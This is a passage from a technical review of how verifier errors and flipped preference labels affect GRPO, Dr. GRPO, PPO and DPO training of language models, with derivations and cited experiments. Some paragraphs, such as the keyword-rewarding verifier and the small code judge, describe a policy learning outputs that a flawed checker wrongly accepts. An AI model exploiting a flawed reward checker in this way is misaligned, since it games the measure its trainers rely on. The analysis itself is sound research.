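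The same change appears in the objective. Bay and Yearick credit Thrampoulidis and colleagues with the result that large-group GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p. This result applies to whatever reward the trainer observes, so with random flips GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √(ρ+ + Jp). The new objective is flatter than the original near p = 0 and p = 1, but it still rises with p when J is positive.

The shift is probably a minor problem in practice. On the Big-Math problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that prompts with a success probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 account for 24.7% of the gradient under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. These figures assume large groups. In their simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%, so GRPO had much less extra weight on these prompts to lose. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the two methods on grade-school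 problems with a one-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO was ahead of GRPO by 0.3 points with one random seed and 1.8 with the other, about the same as the difference between seeds.

Small groups also change the factors. With independent flips and the standard deviations of sampled groups of eight, the factor rises from 0.45 to 0.63 at p = 0.05 and from 0.36 to 0.58 at p = 0.95, but stays at 0.70 at p = 0.5.

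### When the factor is only a smaller learning rate

If J is the same on every prompt and the objective contains only the reward, noisy Dr. GRPO takes the same average step as clean Dr. GRPO with its learning rate multiplied by J. At J = 0.7, raising the learning rate by 43% restores the average step but also makes the random scatter 43% larger, so the signal is still weaker relative to the noise than with clean rewards. Many trainers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. This largely cancels the factor J without any change to the learning rate, but it doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio either.

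A KL penalty breaks the equivalence, because the flips shrink the reward gradient and leave the penalty's gradient alone:

J∇p − β∇KL = J(∇p − (β/J)∇KL)

Training with random flips is then like training on accurate rewards with a smaller learning rate and a stronger penalty. With J = 0.7, a β of 0.01 acts like a β of 0.0143. The stronger penalty is a true bias because it changes the best policy under the objective. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, each correct response could grow by a factor of about 22,000 relative to each wrong one. Random flips at J = 0.7 reduce that factor to e⁷, or about 1,100.

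For GRPO, the flips bias the gradient even without a penalty, because no single learning rate can offset a factor of 0.70 on one prompt and 0.36 on another. This bias doesn't necessarily make the gradient worse, since each prompt's gradient still points towards its correct responses and GRPO's usual weighting of prompts was itself a design choice.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained five small models with Dr. GRPO and random flips at ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2. Every run had the same J, but the loss of accuracy varied widely.

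| Model | Test problems | Accurate rewards | With flips | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Grade school | 74.3% | 69.4% | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Grade school | 65.7% | 59.8% | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 12.8 |

The main runs used a fixed seed, a KL penalty with β = 0.01 and ten passes over the data. A run on accurate rewards with a 30% lower learning rate would help show how much of each loss comes from slower training. Without one, J describes the average step well but is little help in predicting how many points a particular model will lose, which depends on the whole course of training, including whether the run is long enough to make up for smaller steps.

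### When J differs between prompts

If each prompt x has its own error rates, the Dr. GRPO gradient over the whole dataset is the average of J(x)∇p(x). As long as the rates stay fixed, training maximises a weighted accuracy in which each prompt counts in proportion to its J. Writing J̄ for the average,

E[J(x)∇p(x)] = J̄ E[∇p(x)] + Cov(J(x), ∇p(x))

Using one pooled J for the dataset ignores the covariance, which is safe only if prompts with good and bad verifiers require the same changes to the policy.

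Error rates often differ between prompts. For Qwen3-8B, the exact-match verifier in the language audit had a J of 0.93 in Chinese and 0.36 in Japanese. If its errors were random, a gain in true accuracy on Japanese prompts would count only 39% as much as the same gain on Chinese ones. Difficulty can have a similar effect. In the audits above, the verifier that worked without a reference answer had a ρ− of 0.49 on the hardest problems and 0.006 on the easiest. If ρ+ were 0.1 in both groups, J would be 0.41 and 0.89, and even Dr. GRPO would give more weight to the easy problems.

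When J is zero, the expected update is zero, and when J is negative, the update makes correct responses less likely on average. Rad and colleagues find that this reversal also occurs in GRPO, because dividing by a positive standard deviation can't change the update's sign.

A wrong reference answer can easily make J negative. The verifier rejects every correct response, so ρ− = 1, and rewards a wrong response only if it matches the reference answer. If 30% of wrong responses match, then ρ+ = 0.3 and J = −0.3. If the policy never produces the reference answer, every reward is 0 and the prompt has no effect. A wrong reference answer therefore does the most harm when it is a mistake the policy tends to make.

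GRPO's normalisation increases this harm. If the policy solves the problem half the time, the verifier with the wrong key rewards only 15% of responses, so σ̃ is 0.36 and the factor is −0.42, compared with −0.30 for Dr. GRPO. All the false positives also fall on one answer, so the errors aren't random. J describes the average wrong response, but the update favours the answer in the key over all others, correct or wrong.

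Suppose 90% of prompts have J = 0.9 and the other 10% have J = −0.3, so the average is 0.78. If all the prompts require the same skill, so that ∇p(x) is similar for all of them, the prompts with positive J outweigh the rest and the policy improves on both groups. If the policy can learn each prompt separately, for instance by memorising answers, it gets worse on the 10% with negative J. A real model falls somewhere in between, and may memorise more if it sees the same prompts many times. So when average J is positive, general skills should improve, but the policy may still get worse on some training prompts.

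### Where the factor comes from

The same algebra appeared in research on classifiers long before RLVR. In 1988, Angluin and Laird proposed a model in which every training label flips with the same probability, below one half. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) allowed different flip rates for positive and negative examples, as long as they sum to less than 1, which is the condition J > 0. It showed how to use known flip rates to build a loss on flipped labels whose average over the flips equals the clean loss. It also proved that a suitably weighted error rate on flipped labels equals J/2 times the clean error rate plus a constant, so the same classifier minimises both.

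The weighting is necessary because a classifier compares a probability with a fixed threshold. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, most of an example's observed labels are positive only if its true probability of being positive is at least 0.57, instead of 0.5, so a classifier fitted to the flipped labels without weights would apply the wrong threshold. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, because it compares the average rewards of responses with each other, and ρ+ + J r* keeps them in the right order whenever J is positive.

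*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives a closer parallel for the case where both flip rates equal τ. The expected loss under these flips is 1 − 2τ times the clean loss, plus τ times the sum of the losses for the two possible labels. With equal flip rates, J is also 1 − 2τ. The extra term is harmless only if the sum is constant, which it isn't for the logistic loss commonly used in classifiers. The corresponding term in the policy gradient is ρ+, which is constant by definition.

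Wang, Liu and Li brought the method to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) and tested it on simulated control tasks and Atari games. They describe the noise with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true reward level is observed as each possible level. For two levels, the matrix's determinant is J. They replace observed rewards with substitutes whose average is the true reward, and they prove an upper bound on the number of samples that a form of Q-learning needs with these substitutes. The bound grows as 1/J², so at J = 0.7 it is about twice as large as with accurate rewards.

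When a game gives a reward at every step, even a constant error can matter, because it adds up to more over a longer game. An agent that wrongly receives an extra 0.1 at each step has a reason to keep playing. The cancellation of ρ+ in group-based training relies on each response having a single reward, so it may not carry over to language-model agents that receive a reward at each step.

### Assumptions behind the factors

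The formulas assume rewards of 0 or 1. With two levels, flips can only keep the order of the average rewards or reverse it, and the sign of J determines which. With three levels, flips can reverse the order of some pairs and keep the order of others. Suppose a judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1, but raises half-credit responses to full marks 80% of the time and lowers full-credit responses to half marks 60% of the time. The half-credit responses then earn 0.9 on average and the full-credit ones 0.7, so training pushes the policy toward partly correct responses over fully correct ones, even though both still earn more than wrong ones. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024), which extends the work by Wang and colleagues to continuous rewards, explicitly allows for noise that changes which policy is best.

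They also assume that, among responses to the same prompt, the chance of a flip depends only on whether the response is correct. Deterministic checkers break this assumption. If a checker accepts decimals but not fractions, the gradient also pushes the policy towards decimals, and J doesn't capture this effect. The covariance formula still holds, but using it requires knowing the error on each kind of response.

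The GRPO factor also uses expected values in place of each sampled group's mean and standard deviation. Finite groups distort GRPO's advantages even when every reward is correct. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that correct responses in groups with mixed rewards get advantages that are, on average, too small on hard prompts and too large on sufficiently easy ones.

Finally, the formulas leave out clipping. Ordinary clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, so a flip that changes the sign can also change which tokens lose their gradient. Rad and colleagues calculate that this has no first-order effect when steps are small compared with the clipping limits. When the policy that generates the responses lags behind the one in training, trainers weight each response or token by a probability ratio and often cap the ratio. Han and Hu show that with a cap, the weighted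 score no longer averages to zero, so a constant error in the rewards would bias an update without a baseline. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant. If the cap doesn't depend on the rewards, random flips still multiply the Dr. GRPO gradient by J, although capping the ratios of individual tokens generally adds a separate bias, even with perfect rewards.

El Mansouri and colleagues ran one direct test of clipping. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with Dr. GRPO for 50 steps on flipped rewards, with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2. Accuracy was 51.3% without clipping and 57.0% with PPO's usual clipping limits. They didn't report matching runs on accurate rewards, so the gain may come from more stable training in general rather than protection against flips.

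## What averaging over a group removes and what it leaves

El Mansouri and colleagues derive a factor, J, that weakens the gradient equally in a group of eight and a group of eight thousand. Yet their abstract claims that group-based methods "inherently mitigate individual-level noise". Xin gives a weaker and more common argument for group-based training, that if verifier errors are independent, a single error has little effect because the baseline averages over many responses.

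### How far the proofs go

The theorems by El Mansouri and colleagues treat the group's mean and standard deviation as exact expectations, as if the group were infinitely large. None of them includes the group size G, so they can't show that noise falls as groups grow. The comparative experiments all use five responses per prompt.

Two results come closest to supporting the claim. One is that when J is positive and each iteration fully solves its KL-penalised objective, the success probability always stays above that of the starting model. This isn't specific to groups, since plain REINFORCE with the same penalty has the same property: correct responses still receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones.

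The other is a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound subtracts a penalty for moving the policy. For a single prompt, the penalty's coefficient is (1 − σ)/σ with accurate rewards and (J − σ̃)/σ̃ with flips. At a success probability of 0.05, with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, flips lower the coefficient from 3.6 to 1.0. El Mansouri and colleagues call this a flattening effect, but they concede that training with a fixed β does not benefit from it.

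The same paper proves that flips lower the final success probability under a KL penalty. Its theory therefore supports only a weak version of the claim, that random flips leave the average update pointing in the right direction if J is positive.

### Scatter, attenuation and shared errors

To see what a group does average out, write each observed reward as

r̃ᵢ = ρ+ + J r*ᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is the random part of the error, which averages zero given whether the response is correct. Dr. GRPO's update from one group is then

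(1/G) Σ (r̃ᵢ − m̃) ∇log π(yᵢ) = J × (clean update) + (1/G) Σ (εᵢ − ε̄) ∇log π(yᵢ)

The clean update is what the same responses would have produced with accurate rewards, and m̃ and ε̄ are group averages. The last term is scatter, and its standard deviation falls roughly as 1/√G if the flips are independent. The factor J in front of the clean update doesn't change with G. Rad and colleagues point out that when J = 0, no sample size recovers a signal.

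Suppose half of a group's responses are correct. One measure of the signal is the average observed reward of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones. This difference is 1 when the rewards are accurate. The table compares independent flips at ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2 to a verifier that reverses all the rewards in a group together 15% of the time. Both have J = 0.7.

| Group size | Average gap | Standard deviation, independent flips | Standard deviation, whole-group flips |
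|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.250 | 0.714 |
| 32 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.714 |
| 128 | 0.70 | 0.063 | 0.714 |

When flips apply to the whole group, the gap is always +1 or −1, and sampling more responses to the same prompt doesn't change its sign. Only averaging over more prompts, or over repeated visits to the same prompt with fresh flips, reduces this scatter.

Using a larger group does not remove errors tied to a property of the response. Suppose the verifier rewards every wrong response that contains a certain keyword, and 30% of wrong responses do. The average gap between correct and wrong responses is again 0.70, and its scatter shrinks in larger groups. But as the group grows, the Dr. GRPO advantage of a wrong response with the keyword approaches +0.35, when it should be −0.50.

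When reward flips are independent, the scatter they add to the gradient depends on the total number of responses in the batch. A batch of 64 prompts with 8 responses each has about the same scatter from flips as a batch of 16 prompts with 32 responses each, since both contain 512 responses. When a flip affects a whole group, the second batch has more scatter, because it contains only 16 independent draws of the error, compared with 64 in the first.

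Subtracting the group mean also removes little of the error in any individual response's score. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that when judge scores have independent errors, each response is left with its own error minus the group's average error. In a group of size G, the variance of this remaining error is 1 − 1/G times the original, so a group of eight removes only an eighth of the variance. If the judge's errors are as large as the true differences within the group, a response one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage with the wrong sign 14% of the time in groups of eight and 16% of the time in very large groups. Most responses are closer to the mean and get the wrong sign more often.

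Subtracting the group mean fully removes an error only if the error changes every response's reward by the same amount. The correlated errors that Xin measured within groups do not meet this condition, because a flip raises the reward of a wrong response and lowers the reward of a correct one.

### Eight wrong responses

Take a group of eight wrong responses, which should produce no update. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the chance that at least one of them earns the reward is

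1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

If all eight responses in a group are wrong and each has an independent 10% chance of a false reward, exactly one is rewarded in 38% of groups. Under GRPO, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38. In another 15% of groups, two responses are rewarded. They each get +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. These advantages depend only on how many responses are rewarded. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a rewarded response as √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of rewarded and unrewarded responses.

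Groups with no rewarded response are common. About 65% of the groups that Xin analysed had eight identical rewards under three of the four checker configurations. Since the average reward was about 26%, at least 38% of all groups must have had no rewarded response.

If the false positives are random, each response in the group is equally likely to receive one. On average, a response gets an advantage of +2.65 as the only winner once for every seven times it gets −0.38 as one of the losers, and these sum to zero. The expected update is therefore zero and the false rewards add only variance, although a long run of random updates can still make a policy drift.

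This scatter shrinks more slowly under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO as the group grows. The next table gives its root-mean-square size, in units of the typical length of ∇log π, for a prompt the policy never solves.

| Group size | Chance of a false reward | GRPO advantage of a lone false reward | Scatter, GRPO | Scatter, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | +2.65 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 81% | +3.87 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
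| 64 | 99.9% | +7.94 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

A 1/√G rule predicts a fall by a factor of 2.8 between 8 and 64 responses. With GRPO, the factor is only 2.1, because larger groups are more likely to contain a false reward, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the resulting advantages. Part of the gap between the last two columns is just a difference in scale, since GRPO's advantages are twice as large as Dr. GRPO's even in a balanced group.

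Now suppose that 10% of the policy's wrong responses give the answer 0, and the verifier always accepts that answer. The chance that a group of eight contains a false reward is still 57%, and the advantages in any one group look the same as before, but the positive ones now always go to responses with the answer 0. Averaged over groups of eight, a response with the answer 0 gets +2.09 and the others get −0.23. In very large groups, the averages are +3.00 and −0.33. This bias pushes the policy towards the answer 0 until nearly every response gives it and the advantages vanish.

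*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single false positive distorts advantages most in unbalanced groups. By the paper's formula, a false positive that is the only reward in a group of eight changes the GRPO advantages by a total of 5.29. If three correct responses also earn the reward, the total is 3.55. Without the division by the standard deviation, the total would be 1.75 in both groups, so the sensitivity to balance comes entirely from that division.

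Shen and colleagues also trained GRPO while independently flipping response rewards. With 10% flipped, GRPO learned more slowly than their modified method, and with 20% flipped, it made no meaningful progress in 100 steps. J was still 0.6 at 20%, so the rewards still favored correct responses on average. Scatter around that average may explain the failure, but 100 steps is too short to tell slow learning from none.

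### Flipping a whole group

The opposite extreme is a verifier that sometimes reverses every reward in a group at once. If each reward r becomes 1 − r, the group mean m becomes 1 − m and the standard deviation s stays the same. Each GRPO advantage changes sign:

((1 − rᵢ) − (1 − m)) / s = −(rᵢ − m) / s = −Aᵢ

If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p)Aᵢ − pAᵢ = (1 − 2p)Aᵢ

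Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) prove this identity, which is exact for groups of any size, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. J also equals 1 − 2p here, so the factor is J on both easy and hard prompts, even with GRPO's division. Each update is either the clean one or its exact reverse, so the flips add no scatter in new directions. In a group of eight wrong responses, a flip changes every reward from 0 to 1, so the advantages remain zero and the flip does no harm.

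Independent flips give each response the same expected reward as the other kind of flip at the same rate, but not the same expected GRPO advantage. For example, in a group with one correct response out of eight and a flip rate of 10%, the correct response earns 0.9 on average and each wrong one earns 0.1 under both kinds of flip, but the correct response's expected advantage differs between them.

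| | Accurate rewards | Independent flips | Whole-group flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +0.88 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| GRPO | +2.65 | +1.86 | +2.12 |

Dr. GRPO's advantage is linear in the rewards, so its average depends only on the average rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, so its average advantage also depends on how the numerator and denominator vary together. When only one response in the group is correct, independent flips often add a second or third rewarded response, which reduces the correct one's advantage. In a group with four correct responses, the two kinds of flip give nearly the same result, +0.82 and +0.80.

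Because clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, the factor 1 − 2p holds only for tokens whose probability ratio is inside the clipping range. For tokens outside it, Plesner and colleagues show that the flips add a term to the expected objective that pushes the ratio back towards the range. The identity also fails if the trainer gives some responses a fixed penalty that the flips don't change, because reversing the other rewards then no longer reverses all the advantages.

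Suppose instead that the verifier makes two independent draws for each group, one that turns all correct responses into failures with probability a and one that turns all wrong responses into successes with probability b. If neither error occurs, the group keeps its advantages, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b). If both occur, the advantages are reversed, which has probability ab. If only one occurs, all rewards become equal and the update disappears. At a = b = 0.1, 81% of groups keep their advantages, 1% have them reversed and 18% have them erased, which gives the same average as before but half the variance. Swapping a and b doesn't change these probabilities. Plesner and colleagues used this process in a 25-setting sweep of unequal error rates, and they point out that the sweep therefore can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm.

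### Noise in reward-model scores

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further problem when rewards are continuous scores. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which concerns recommendation systems, shows that the squared GRPO advantages in a group add up to the same total unless all the rewards are equal. So if eight responses are equally good and their scores differ by a few hundredths only because of noise, the update is as large as for a group with real differences in quality.

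*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division improved both win rates and response diversity. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and accurate.

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that when a large error gives one response in a group of G an extreme score, that response gets an advantage of about √G, however extreme the score is, and the differences among the other responses' advantages shrink towards zero. Suppose seven responses have correct scores of 1 to 7 and the reward model wrongly gives the eighth a score of 100. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.64, and the other seven get between −0.47 and −0.28, so even the best of the seven is pushed down, about 60% as hard as the worst.

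### Small groups with accurate rewards

Small groups can distort advantages even when every reward is correct. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* considers only groups with mixed rewards, meaning at least one success and one failure. On a prompt with a success probability of 0.1, excluding the groups of eight in which every response fails raises the average group mean from 0.1 to 0.176. Advantages in the remaining groups, before any division by the standard deviation, are on average 0.076 too low. The error falls to 0.023 with 16 responses and 0.0001 with 64. On easy prompts the advantages are too high instead, and at a success probability of 0.5 the error is zero.

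This doesn't mean that Dr. GRPO's gradient points the wrong way, because the average error over all groups, including those without mixed rewards, is zero, as the paper's revised version explains. A correct response to this prompt gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.90, but nearly all of the reduction comes from Dr. GRPO's usual factor of 7/8, which is the same for every prompt. Discarding groups with equal rewards doesn't change the relative weight of prompts either, because those groups contribute nothing to the gradient.

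In GRPO, a correct response to a prompt with a success probability of 0.1 gets an average advantage of +2.09 in groups of eight, compared with +3.00 in very large groups. At a success probability of 0.5, the figures are +0.93 and +1.00. Small groups therefore remove much of the extra weight that GRPO would otherwise give to hard prompts, and they do the same for very easy prompts. For a correct response to an easy prompt, whether the advantage is too small or too large depends on whether one includes the groups in which every response succeeded. At a success probability of 0.9, the average advantage in groups of eight is +0.23 with those groups included and +0.45 without them, compared with +0.33 in very large groups.

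### Four kinds of noise in code training

Plesner and colleagues compared group-level and response-level noise directly. They trained models with GRPO on 374 problems from MBPP, with 16 responses per prompt, and measured the results on 90 other problems. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the response contains no code block. They reversed 10% of the test results in four ways:

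- each result of each response independently;
- all results of a randomly chosen response;
- one test's results for every response in the group;
- all results for the whole group.

All four give a response the same expected reward. The scores below are from the last evaluation, with the number of runs in brackets.

| Noise at 10% | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
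| Each result | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |
| Whole response | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test, whole group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| Whole group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |

Noise in individual responses' rewards lowered performance by 2.0 to 4.9 points, while noise shared by the whole group lowered it by at most 1.5. A likely reason is how each kind of noise affects groups in which every response is correct. If each reward in a group of 16 correct responses is flipped independently with 10% probability, 81% of such groups contain at least one false failure, and a lone failure gets an advantage of −3.87. Flipping the whole group's rewards together keeps them equal, so the group produces no update. The larger drop from response-level noise fits the theory, but most of the noisy settings have only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

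Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. Each score is the average of the evaluations at steps 239 and 259, and differences from the clean runs are in percentage points.

| Flip rate | J | Runs | Score | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
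| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At a flip rate of 20%, the loss is probably below 3 points, but the data don't establish that it is below 1. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs on one fixed set of 90 problems. At 50%, the runs varied widely. Their average final score was below the untrained model's 0.487, but their best scores averaged 0.599. The test results carried no information at that rate, but the penalty for missing code was still accurate, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

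The tolerance at moderate rates also depends on the trainer drawing new flips each time a problem comes up. At 48 prompts per step, it visited each problem about 33 times in 260 steps, so flips that don't average out within a group can average out over those visits. A wrong reference answer stays wrong on every visit, so the sweep gives little evidence about how much of that kind of error a run can tolerate.

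Other models may also tolerate less noise. Gupta and Joshi describe PPO experiments that flipped rewards by question. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped and 75.9% with none flipped, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4. Plesner and colleagues saw no such collapse in Llama 3.1 8B on code, but they ran each noisy setting only once, and the model's scores fell well below their peak even with accurate rewards.

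Other runs replaced the unit tests with a judge model, which read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869, close to the clean runs. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and finished at 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The loss with the smaller judge was far larger than with any whole-group flip rate up to 40%.

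Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, so the small judge didn't fail by rejecting good code. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.72 to 0.85, which puts its precision between 0.56 and 0.81. If it repeatedly accepts the same kinds of wrong code, the policy can learn to write them, and no group size would prevent that. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because there was only one run per judge. Plesner and colleagues also measured each judge only on the code of the policy it had trained, so part of the small judge's low precision may reflect a worse policy.

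## Tracing flipped preference labels through a reward model

In RLHF, a wrong preference label affects the policy only through the reward model trained on the labels. This training changes the form of the error, because a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, whereas a verifier with random errors may reward a wrong response once and reject it the next time.

### How often annotators disagree

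One way to check preference labels is to ask the same people again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared pairs of responses, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, with a sampling error of about ±11 points. Agreement was low when they had first called one response only "slightly better".

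Agreement between different people falls in a similar range. *TaP* (2025) found that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, compared with 60% to 75% elsewhere. Language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of the pairs, but this may partly reflect shared mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judge models together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

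*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published rates at which preference labels disagree with a more trusted source, such as experts. These were 19% to 37% for crowd workers on a chatbot test and 21% to 37% for reward models on various tasks. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's labels differed from 25% of the human labels in one widely used dataset and 20% in another. Training on the reversed labels gave better results in both cases, which suggests that most of the labels in dispute were wrong.

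Agreement rates don't translate directly into error rates, because annotators can also disagree when two responses are close in quality. Suppose one response in each pair is clearly better, and annotators pick the wrong one with probability ε, independently each time. Two labels for the same pair then agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which is 68% at ε = 0.2. The Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a response is a logistic function of the score gap, gives the same 68% without any mistakes if every pair has a gap of 1.39, at which people choose the higher-scoring response 80% of the time. The test-retest result therefore fits both a 20% error rate and a set of close calls.

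*Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses that disagreement can also come from ambiguous questions or different values. If 60% of annotators firmly prefer response A and 40% firmly prefer B, a reward model fitted to all of their labels gives A a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The lead would be the same if every annotator weakly preferred A and chose it 60% of the time. In the first case, nobody has made a mistake, and someone has to decide whose preference defines the true reward.

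Some annotators seem to answer without a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which one person rated nearly identical material twice. In the PRISM dataset, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of 683 cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, the figure was 35.7%, but the prompts in four of its seven pairs differed in how harmful they were, so some of the rating differences were justified. For the other three pairs, whose prompts had equivalent meanings, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

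The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. However, random answers on a bounded scale move averages towards the middle, so carelessness could explain part of the difference if most of the prompts were harmful. It is still unknown whether removing these annotators produces a better reward model.

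### How uniform flips compress score gaps

Let Δ be the true score of response A minus that of response B, and suppose every label flips with the same probability ε. The recorded label favours A if the annotator prefers A and no flip occurs, or prefers B and a flip does:

P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) logistic(Δ) + ε (1 − logistic(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) logistic(Δ)

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit makes no allowance for flips. With enough labels on this pair, it settles on the gap that reproduces the observed preference, ln(P/(1 − P)). At ε = 0.2, the results are:

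| True gap | Labels favouring A | Fitted gap | Fitted ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 63.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 72.8% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 77.2% | 1.22 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 79.6% | 1.36 | 0.27 |

However much better A is, at least a fifth of the labels still favor B, so the fitted gap can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. Flipping labels multiplies very small gaps by 1 − 2ε, which is J for a verifier whose two error rates both equal ε, and shrinks larger gaps by a greater proportion.

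Flipped labels preserve the order of any single pair as long as the flip rate ε is below one half, but they shrink the score gaps inconsistently. For three responses with true scores of 2, 1 and 0, labels with ε = 0.2 imply a gap of 0.57 between neighbours, or 1.14 in total, while direct comparisons of the best and worst responses imply 0.99. No set of scores satisfies all three comparisons. If annotators label each pair equally often, the best fit is a gap of 0.52 between neighbours.

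Group-based training undoes only part of this compression, because flips shrink some gaps more than others. If they multiplied every gap by 0.6, the group's standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and GRPO's advantages would stay the same. Suppose a group has four responses with true scores of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and annotators compared only the worst response with each of the others. A reward model can then match every fitted gap exactly.

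| True score | Fitted score at ε = 0.2 | GRPO advantage, true scores | GRPO advantage, fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.17 | −1.45 |
| 1 | 0.57 | −0.65 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 1.22 | +0.39 | +0.79 |
| 5 | 1.36 | +1.43 | +1.06 |

The reward model ranks the responses correctly, but the best response's lead over the second best falls from 1.04 to 0.27, and the policy gradient weights the second-best response twice as heavily as it should. Under Dr. GRPO, the smaller gaps also weaken the reward gradient relative to any KL penalty.

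### What label-flip experiments found

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of flips with DPO (direct preference optimization), a method that skips the separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the response's score and fits it to the labels with the same logistic formula, so flips shrink the gaps between scores in the same way. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model, instead of humans, to label preferences between responses from a 770-million-parameter policy on summarisation and dialogue. They corrupted 5% to 50% of these preferences, then counted how often the trained policy's responses beat those of the starting model.

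Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the policy still beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50% it did worse than the starting model. The 30-point drop, which the paper's abstract presents as the main result, applies only when the labels are close to random.

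The acceleration probably occurs because each label carries less information as noise increases. For small reward gaps, the information falls as (1 − 2ε)², so a label carries 16% as much information as a clean one at 30% noise, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. Unlimited data would still reveal the correct order of the responses at these noise levels, but a real dataset eventually becomes too small to recover it.

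Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: uniform flips, flips that are more likely when two responses have similar scores, and Gaussian errors added to the scores. At equal rates, all three did similar damage. None of them depended on length or style, so noise that does could still have a different effect. Stronger KL penalties and more dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, generally didn't help.

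### Losses that allow for flips

If the flip rate is known, a different loss can undo the compression. Write L(A over B) for the ordinary loss on a label that favours A. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace it with

[(1 − ε) L(A over B) − ε L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

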